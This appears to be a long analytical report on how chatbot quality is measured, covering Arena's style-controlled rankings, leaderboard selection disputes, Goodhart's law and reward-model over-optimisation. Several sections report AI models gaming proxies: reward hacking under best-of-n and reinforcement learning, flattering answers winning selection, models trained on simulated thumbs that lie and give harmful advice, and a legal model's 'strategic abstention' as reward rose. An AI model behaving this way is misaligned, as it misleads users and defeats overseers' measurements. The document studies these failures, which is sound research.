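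Older studies also give mixed results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.83. That is the strongest evidence for using ratings, but the participants judged correctness themselves, so a halo effect could explain part of it. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) found that the share of factually correct sentences predicted overall satisfaction poorly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. When the model gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78 percent of its incorrect answers and 67 percent of its correct ones. The researchers attribute this to their choice of hard questions, but hard questions are also where a team most needs to know whether its ratings track correctness.

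Satisfaction seems to track task completion better when comparing models. In the average scores that Li and colleagues published for tasks in their original wording, completion and satisfaction have a correlation of about 0.9 across the nine models, or 0.7 without the weakest model. But the simulated users knew the exact task, and the same underlying model played the users and graded many of the results, so real users' ratings would probably follow completion less closely. Bodhwani and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between satisfaction and success across 12 versions of one agent, too weak to distinguish from chance.

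Their judge that was given the task and actions ranked 25 agents with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, it ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 50 percent. For pairs further apart, it did so less than 1 percent of the time. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence for choosing between two similar ones, even when the score accounts for the outcome.

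## Separating tone from substance in preference rankings

Public leaderboards rank dozens of models by users' votes. A model can rank higher because its answers are better or because they are longer and friendlier, and the votes alone don't show which. Two organisations that run such leaderboards try to separate these causes by estimating how much a pleasing style affects votes and subtracting that effect from each model's score.

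### From votes to a ranking

The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. Visitors type their own prompts and cast side-by-side votes on answers from two unnamed models. Arena calls each comparison a battle. A simple average of wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, here with one strength β for each model in place of a score for each answer:

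$$P(\text{left model wins})=\sigma(\beta_L-\beta_R),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The subscripts *L* and *R* stand for the models shown on the left and right. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best predict the recorded votes.

The difference between two strengths is expressed in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. Log-odds add up along a chain of opponents, so the model can predict battles that never took place. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, A should beat C 69 percent of the time. That prediction can fail if, for example, C is unusually good at the kind of prompt A handles badly.

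For display, Arena converts strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. Each score has a confidence interval, and Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number whose whole interval lies below its own. A model in third place may therefore have a spread of first to sixth.

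### Adding terms for style

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, proposed an adjustment that the research group LMSYS (2024) published while it still ran the site. They added the differences in style between the two answers to the formula. With the later terms for emoji and tone, it becomes

$$P(\text{left model wins})=\sigma\big(\beta_L-\beta_R+\gamma_{\text{len}}z_{\text{len}}+\gamma_{\text{fmt}}z_{\text{fmt}}+\gamma_{\text{emo}}z_{\text{emo}}+\gamma_{\text{tone}}z_{\text{tone}}\big)$$

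Each *z* is the left answer's length, formatting, emoji or positive tone minus the right answer's, so it is negative if the right answer has more. Each γ is the change in the log-odds of a vote for the left answer when that difference grows by one unit. The regression estimates the γs and the βs together, so each β now measures a model's strength when the two answers have the same style. In practice, formatting has separate terms for headers, bold text and lists, and tone has one for each label a classifier can give.

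Twenty extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measure the difference in length by dividing the difference in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, by the total for both answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.4 in log-odds, which is a win rate of 60 percent, or about 70 Elo points. A's answers are one unit more positive in tone than B's, and each unit adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. The adjusted lead is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is a win rate of 52.5 percent, or about 17 Elo points. A is still ahead, but adjusting for tone removes three quarters of its lead.

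The regression can estimate the 0.3 only because the difference in tone varies from one battle to the next. If A wins 52.5 percent of its battles with B when the two are equally warm, and 60 percent when A is one unit warmer, then that unit adds 0.3 to A's log-odds of winning. If A were always one unit warmer than B, a strength advantage of 0.4 with no effect of tone would fit their battles just as well as an advantage of 0.1 with a tone effect of 0.3. The regression would then have to estimate the effect from other models' battles, on the assumption that a unit of tone has the same effect for every model and on every prompt.

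When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled only for length and formatting, the ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect, which fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without helping them spot errors.

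### Arena's analysis of sentiment

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, read each chat and label the chatbot's tone as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and judge style, not subject matter, so a calm answer about a disaster should count as neutral. It gave each model's side of a conversation one label.

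The first column of numbers gives the coefficients estimated with all the style terms, and the second gives those estimated with only the emoji and tone terms.

| Feature | All style terms | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
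| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The method normalises the features so that their coefficients can be compared, so a unit is not one word or one emoji. One unit of length raises the win rate in an even contest to 55.9 percent, while one unit of very positive tone raises it to 50.7 percent. If the worked example used Arena's 0.0285 instead of the invented 0.3, A's win rate would fall only from 60 to 59 percent. Emoji made almost no difference, although Chen and colleagues had suspected that they might matter.

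Controlling for length and formatting removes about a third of the effect of a very positive tone, so part of what looks like a preference for cheerful answers is a preference for long, well-formatted ones. The raw win rates are even more misleading because they aren't adjusted for length or for which models wrote the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also the more cheerful ones, their strength would account for part of the 64 percent.

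After the full adjustment, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for length was about eight times as large as the one for very positive tone, so these changes cannot all be attributed to sentiment.

### What Arena adjusts for now

Chen and colleagues said they would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but it isn't clear whether they did. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, shows no added control for tone or emoji through 26 October 2026. The log wouldn't include a change made between April and July 2025, but Arena probably still controls only for length and formatting.

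Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In May 2026, it added two more terms to the regression for these four rankings, both for votes it collects by turning an ordinary chat into a battle. One corrects for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Anyone who quotes an Arena rank should say whether it is style-controlled, and shouldn't describe a style-controlled rank as free of the effects of tone.

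### Scale's leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built in a similar way from votes in the company's own chat application. While users are talking to one model, the application offers them a comparison with another. Scale's formula has terms for length, formatting and loading time, but none for tone.

Longer answers won more often here too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Like Arena's raw figures for tone, these percentages don't separate the effect of length from the quality of the models that write longer answers. The table shows how some models' ranks changed when Scale adjusted for one feature at a time and then for all three.

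| Model | Raw votes | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. It is unclear whether adjusting for loading time corrects a bias or removes something useful, because a model with extended thinking takes time to work through a problem before it answers. The adjustment moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and it may have discounted any benefit of the thinking along with the effect of the wait.

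The thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts, but few prompts were hard. Coding made up 12.4 percent of all prompts and reasoning tasks 4 percent. A model could become much better at reasoning and barely move in a ranking built from such votes, with or without style control.

### What the adjustment can get wrong

Both analyses are observational. Nobody assigned tone or length to answers at random, so the effect of anything that tends to accompany a style can be mistaken for an effect of the style itself. Suppose voters ignore tone and care only whether an answer solves their problem, but models write cheerfully when they have solved it and cautiously when they haven't. Cheerful answers will win more often, and the regression might give tone a coefficient of 0.3 per unit. A's lead over B would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even though all of it came from solving voters'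 problems. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give a similar example for length. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit for the explanation.

The adjustment can also leave flattery in. Suppose the shop owner sees two answers of equal length in the same calm tone. One says "Yes, the two changes cancel out," and the other says "No, you are 4 percent down." Every *z* is zero, so the formula reduces to plain Bradley–Terry, and a vote for the first answer counts in full towards its model's strength. Arena's classifier labels enthusiasm and friendliness, not agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement raised the ratings, while a friendly style made no detectable difference. Random errors in the tone labels would also push the estimated effect of tone towards zero and leave more of that effect in the scores.

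A single style coefficient may not suit every kind of prompt. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, so it went back to plain Bradley–Terry as the default for the search ranking while it studied the difference.

Even a perfect adjustment would only estimate which answer people prefer when the two are equally long and equally warm. If raters can't tell whether two medicines are safe together, the regression won't correct their judgement. To find out whether style control brings a ranking closer to correct reasoning, a team would have to grade answers from the same models and check whether the adjusted scores match the grades better than the raw scores do. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Scale AI reports such a comparison. Randomised trials, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang hoped to run, would settle how much style affects preferences, and the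 paired test is a small version of one.

### Reasons to leave tone in

Many people want a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to, so a ranking meant to help them choose one should count tone. A score adjusted for tone describes a product that nobody can use, because Claude and Grok each have their own tone rather than an average one. Good formatting can also make an answer easier to follow or check.

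For some requests, tone is much of the substance. A polite reply to "Roast me", for example, fails even if it is well written. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, and Chen and colleagues think prompts like this are the reason.

These are good reasons for a ranking of enjoyment to include tone, but they don't support the claim that the top model reasons best. Publishing rankings with and without style control, as Arena does for length and formatting, serves both purposes. A model that drops several places when style is controlled for deserves a closer look, though the drop alone doesn't prove its answers are shallow.

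### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Arena users had been voting on a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of its battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its policy.

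The experimental version of Maverick did well with voters, ranking ninth under plain Bradley–Terry in an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank* that uses votes released in July 2025. On Scale's leaderboard, the ordinary Maverick came last of 13 models in raw votes and tied for last after style control. The voters and competing models were different, so the contrast is only suggestive. The experimental version's fall under Arena's adjustment for style and sentiment is also consistent with tuning to please voters. None of these sources graded the two versions for correctness, so whether the tuning harmed the model's reasoning remains open. The episode does show that a company can enter one model for votes and release another.

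### Private tests and published scores

Soon afterwards, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. Google had tested 10. Companies could see each variant's score and publish only the model they preferred. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

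Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. That 17-point gap is as large as A's adjusted lead over B in the worked example. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this:

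| Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise the best score by around 100 points in a simulation | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes |
| Identical models got different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
| Only a few favoured companies could test many variants | Any company could, within capacity, and Cohere itself had tested 9 models since January 2025 |
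| Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard | That test has 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, so it says nothing certain about human votes |

LMArena is right about the simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so neither figure is a safe estimate of what happened on the site. But luck alone can still inflate the top score. The identical models had margins of error of about 20 points either way, and with margins that wide, the best of 27 equally good entries would on average score about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink that error, as LMArena says.

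Fresh votes correct only for luck. If voters really do prefer one of 27 variants, perhaps because its answers are more flattering, its advantage will last. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the site has helped a company find its best model, which is true if "best" means most preferred. Willison objected that LMArena's first public replies did not address the point he found most interesting, that companies could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers.

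Both sides of the dispute over training data have a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent by increasing the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. The ArenaHard win rate doesn't measure the gain in human votes, but the result suggests that a model can improve on Arena's kind of prompt without improving much elsewhere.

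Arena has since changed some of its rules. From September 2025, it marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes came in after release. Its policy at that time still gave higher-scoring public models more battles (LMArena, 2025). The current policy typically gives public models equal chances, with exceptions such as new or leading models (Arena, 2026). A company that offers early access to a model on the site must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

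Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to publish every score. Companies may still test several private variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares the results only with the company. A reader who sees a new model near the top can't tell whether the company tested only that model or chose the most popular of thirty variants.

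## What selecting on a proxy does to quality

A company that tests thirty variants of a model and releases the most popular one uses votes to choose between the variants as well as to measure them. Chat products can also select single answers this way. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes *n* drafts in reply to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring draft. Unlike measurement alone, selection changes which answers people get, and it favours anything that raises the score, including mistakes in the scoring.

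*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example. A model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and the score is 0.6 times an answer's quality plus 0.4 times a feature unrelated to the task. Suppose that feature is charm:

| Answer | Share of drafts | Quality | Charm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and plain | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Passable | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
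| Poor and flattering | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Score and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across all the drafts, so the score would pass almost any validation study. But the flattering answer has the highest score and the lowest quality, and it usually appears in a set of a hundred drafts, though rarely in a set of a few. Average quality rises from 0.74 with a single draft to 0.84 with the highest-scoring of 4, then falls to 0.76 with the highest-scoring of 16 and 0.47 with the highest-scoring of 100.

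### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the score is quality plus noise, so picking the highest score also favors noise. When a team keeps the answer with the best thumbs-up rate out of 16, part of that answer's lead is luck, as with the best of many private variants on Arena. That answer is still the best choice, but if noise and quality have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality.

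In the extremal form, selection picks answers unlike any the team used to check the score. In ordinary chat logs, answers with more positive wording may be more helpful, because curt ones leave things out. But the most positive of 1,000 drafts may open with "What a magnificent question!" and continue with three paragraphs of praise. The team may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship between the score and quality, or the relationship may change completely beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal failures to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

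The causal form requires someone to intervene, not just pick among existing answers. Users often write "thank you" once the chatbot has solved their problem, so thanks and solved problems are correlated in the logs. If the team makes the chatbot end every answer with "I love hearing a thank-you!", users' replies will become more positive, but the chatbot will solve the same number of problems.

The adversarial form involves another party with its own goals. Suppose a company pays a contractor according to the thumbs-up rate, and the contractor then shows the rating buttons only after jokes and good-night messages. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A company also exploits a known measure when it enters a model tuned for votes in a public ranking.

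*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful, and that the regressional form doesn't resemble what the original law described. The distinctions are still useful to a product team because the remedies differ. Collecting more ratings reduces the role of luck in a winning score, but it doesn't stop a contractor from moving the buttons.

### A model with quality and tone

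A simple model shows how much quality a team gains or loses by choosing on a score that partly rewards tone. Let *Q* be reasoning quality and *A* pleasing tone, each measured in standard deviations from its average over all drafts, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The score is

$$P = Q + bA$$

where *b* is the weight of tone relative to quality. It follows that

$$\text{Cov}(Q,P)=1+br,\qquad \text{Cov}(A,P)=b+r,\qquad \text{Var}(P)=1+b^2+2br$$

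If *Q* and *A* are jointly normal, the expected value of *Q* changes in a straight line with *P*, and the slope is Cov(*Q*,*P*)/Var(*P*). Let $z_n$ be the number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* scores exceeds the average score, in expectation. The chosen draft's *P* is then $z_n\sqrt{\text{Var}(P)}$ above average. Multiplying this by the slope, and doing the same for *A*, gives

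$$E[Q]=z_n\,\frac{1+br}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2br}},\qquad E[A]=z_n\,\frac{b+r}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2br}}$$

The square root is positive, so choosing the highest-scoring draft raises expected quality only if 1 + *br* is above zero.

With 16 drafts, $z_n$ is 1.77. If tone counts as much as quality and the two are unrelated (*b* = 1, *r* = 0), quality and tone each rise by 1.77/√2, or 1.25. If tone counts twice as much as quality and warmer drafts tend to be worse reasoned (*b* = 2, *r* = −0.6), then 1 + *br* is −0.2 and the square root is 1.61, so quality falls by 0.22 while tone rises by 1.53. The table extends both cases to other numbers of drafts.

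| Drafts | $z_n$ | Quality, *b* = 1, *r* = 0 | Tone, *b* = 1, *r* = 0 | Quality, *b* = 2, *r* = −0.6 | Tone, *b* = 2, *r* = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.73 | +0.73 | −0.13 | +0.89 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −0.22 | +1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +1.77 | +1.77 | −0.31 | +2.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +2.29 | +2.29 | −0.40 | +2.81 |

When tone and quality are unrelated, choosing drafts by score works fairly well. With 16 drafts, choosing directly on quality would have improved it by 1.77, and choosing by score achieves 71 percent of that gain. But the score rises by 2.5, so a team that reads it as quality will think the improvement is twice as large as it is.

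Since *r* can't be lower than −1, selection can reduce quality only if tone counts for more than quality in the score. With *b* = 2, selection reduces quality when *r* is below −0.5. An average over all prompts can hide such a correlation, because agreement and correctness conflict only when the user is wrong. A team could find that 1 + *br* is well above zero overall and still be choosing worse answers for users who state a mistaken view.

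The model's main assumptions are the normal distributions and a correlation that stays the same however high the score. It also assumes that the drafts are independent and that the score depends only on quality and tone. Independent noise in the score would shrink every gain and loss without changing its sign.

Under these assumptions, the effect on quality is $z_n$ times the ordinary correlation between score and quality. Every extra draft therefore moves quality in the same direction, and a validation study would show which direction to expect. In the example with the flattering answer, quality fell despite a positive correlation because the few highest-scoring drafts did not follow the general pattern.

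### Over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, stronger selection on a reward model first raises true quality and then lowers it, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of this effect. Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers with the smaller models, or trained a language model against them, and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

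To measure how far this moved the answers from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer *y* before the optimisation and $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

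$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly they wear off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

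Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't make quality fall, for the same reason as in the model above. They think the decline was mostly extremal, meaning that optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from.

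These curves don't measure how badly raters judge answers, which is the most important problem with likes. The experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it measured only how badly a reward model predicts those scores. If a team draws the same curve with real likes as the gold score, the peak shows where higher predicted likes stop producing more likes, but correctness may have peaked earlier or fallen from the start.

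### What later work changed

Selecting on a proxy can also lower accuracy as measured against an answer key. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K first rose and then fell as a reward model chose among more drafts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

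Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n, true quality has at most one turning point as the number of drafts grows. It can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable", which is stronger than their theorem, since it also allows steady improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of a score that is wrong but harmless. If a reward model adds the same constant to the true quality of every answer, every score is off, but the ranking is still perfect, so more drafts can't hurt.

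Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat selection as picking from a set of answers with normally distributed quality, using *M* noisy comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*. They prove that the expected gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

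where σ is the standard deviation of quality and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain has two ceilings, one set by how far the answers may move and the other by how much the comparisons reveal. Once *K* passes the second ceiling, the comparisons contain no information to justify further selection, so a team should let *K* grow only with the logarithm of its data.

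Aouad and colleagues tested this formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*) and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of log *M* (R² of 0.95 to 0.99), even when they randomly flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, log *M* itself fitted about as well. Either way, the returns diminish quickly, since 500 times as much data raises the square root of log *M* by only 40 percent. The researchers have not yet tested the formula on human ratings.

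### Heavy-tailed errors

Values far from the average almost never occur in a normal distribution, but they keep occurring in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of incomes or city sizes. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with *t* above zero.

Suppose a score is the sum of quality and an independent error. When both are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from fairly high values of each, so stronger selection keeps finding better answers. But if the error has heavy tails and quality doesn't, a very high score usually comes from a very large error on an answer of ordinary quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case, under some technical conditions, the average quality of the selected answers approaches the average for all answers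 as the selection threshold rises.

They also proved that a limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent this. Suppose an answer scores 1,000 points too high, and the original model gives it once in a million times. A retrained model that gives it once in a hundred times raises its average score by 10 points. The KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two drafts, because the model chooses the other 99 answers in every hundred as it did before. A training penalty on divergence would barely discourage this change.

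*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for how selective one can be. If the error follows a heavy-tailed power law and the score's correlation with the goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14 percent. Best-of-16 selects roughly the top 6 percent, which would need a correlation of 0.998, and no study described so far finds a correlation close to that between likes and correctness. If the errors are normal instead, the paper's approximation allows selecting about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

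Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails and mostly found light ones. They scored random text and chatbot answers, and searched for strings with unusually high scores. If 1 percent of answers had used the best string they found, the KL divergence would have been about 13 and the average score would have risen by less than 0.03. A predicted probability of a like can't have heavy-tailed errors, since it never exceeds 1. Counts such as messages per user or minutes per day can go much higher, so a team that selects on engagement has more reason to worry about extreme values.

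Light tails aren't enough to make selection safe, because the error may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed, the best and worst answers have no error, and answers within one standard deviation of the average have a normal error with a variance of 4. This might be the case if only middling answers varied in how much they flatter. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the 37 percent or so of answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while the 5 percent that score above 3 have an average of only 0.34. (Kwa and colleagues say that average quality returns to 0 in the limit, but with these numbers it slowly approaches 1, the upper edge of the middling group.) They suspect that such dependence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

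### When limits on selection help

A team can limit selection by capping the number of drafts, stopping training early or penalising KL divergence. This works when the score tracks quality over its ordinary range and fails to do so only at the top. With the three kinds of answer above, stopping at 4 drafts gives the whole gain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better quality at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

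Finding where to stop requires some measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing the number of drafts needs a sample of answers scored on both the proxy and true quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) checks how true quality changes with score rank in an audited set, and uses the result to decide when best-of-n should stop. The graded sample should include drafts that won the selection. In the three-answer example, about 28 of 100 winners from the best of 16 would be flattering, compared with about 2 of 100 random drafts.

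Another approach is to be pessimistic about answers the reward model may be misjudging. Huang and colleagues devised a selection rule that stops favoring higher scores beyond a set point, and proved that its results don't deteriorate as the number of drafts grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses pessimism, and its theory assumes that the reward model errs only on features outside its training data. That assumption fits bizarre answers better than flattery. Flattery is common in reward models' training data and people rate it well, so pessimism about unfamiliar features doesn't apply to it.

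Collecting fresh ratings as the model changes should help with extremal errors, because the reward model then learns from the new kinds of answer. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. But if the raters are biased, the new ratings will contain the same bias.

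If 1 + *br* is negative, the only limit that helps is not selecting on that score at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes something close to this in a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. Its accuracy on 84 test questions was 50 percent at step 15, 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45, while the reward rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the loss may come from the model not giving definite answers. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, although training logs often average this figure per token, which would mean it can't be compared with the values for best-of-n. A limit on divergence that looked cautious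 could easily have let the training continue, whereas grading the 84 answers showed the decline within the first tenth of the 476 steps.

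## What happened when models were trained on user signals

The theory of over-optimisation assumes that someone can measure true quality. Companies that train on user signals often can't or don't measure it. Their published experiments show how much the signal rose and what odd behaviours the models developed, but rarely whether the answers became more or less correct.

| System | Signal | Method | Main gain | Main side effect |
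|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | The user's next message | Choosing among 20 replies | Up to 12 points more wins than losses | More controversial replies when chosen to get any response |
| Llama and Gemma models | Thumbs from simulated users | Repeated rounds of training | Higher simulated ratings | Lies, and harmful advice to susceptible users |
| Meta AI | "Love" reactions | One of three rewards in training | 28% more love reactions | Needless goodbyes, lower helpfulness scores |
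| Meta's AI characters | Mostly annotators' choices, plus predicted likes and continued chats | Selecting training answers, then reinforcement learning | Up to 19.4% more engagement depth | One version that users engaged with less |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected code suggestions | Reinforcement learning | 28% higher acceptance rate | Fewer suggestions |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to code edits | Reinforcement learning | 2.28% more edits kept | Broken commands, needless questions |

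### Choosing replies by the expected reaction

Following work on small-talk bots in 2019 and 2020, Pang and colleagues compared several user signals on one chatbot, BlenderBot. For each conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 replies, and a classifier trained on one signal picked the reply with the best predicted reaction. This method, called best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the chatbot itself. Crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply, and GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for unwanted behaviour. In the table, net wins are the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

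| Reaction the classifier predicted | Net wins | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of 20 or more words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| A positive or neutral reply of 5 or more words | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| A positive reply of 5 or more words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
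| A joyful reply of 5 or more words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

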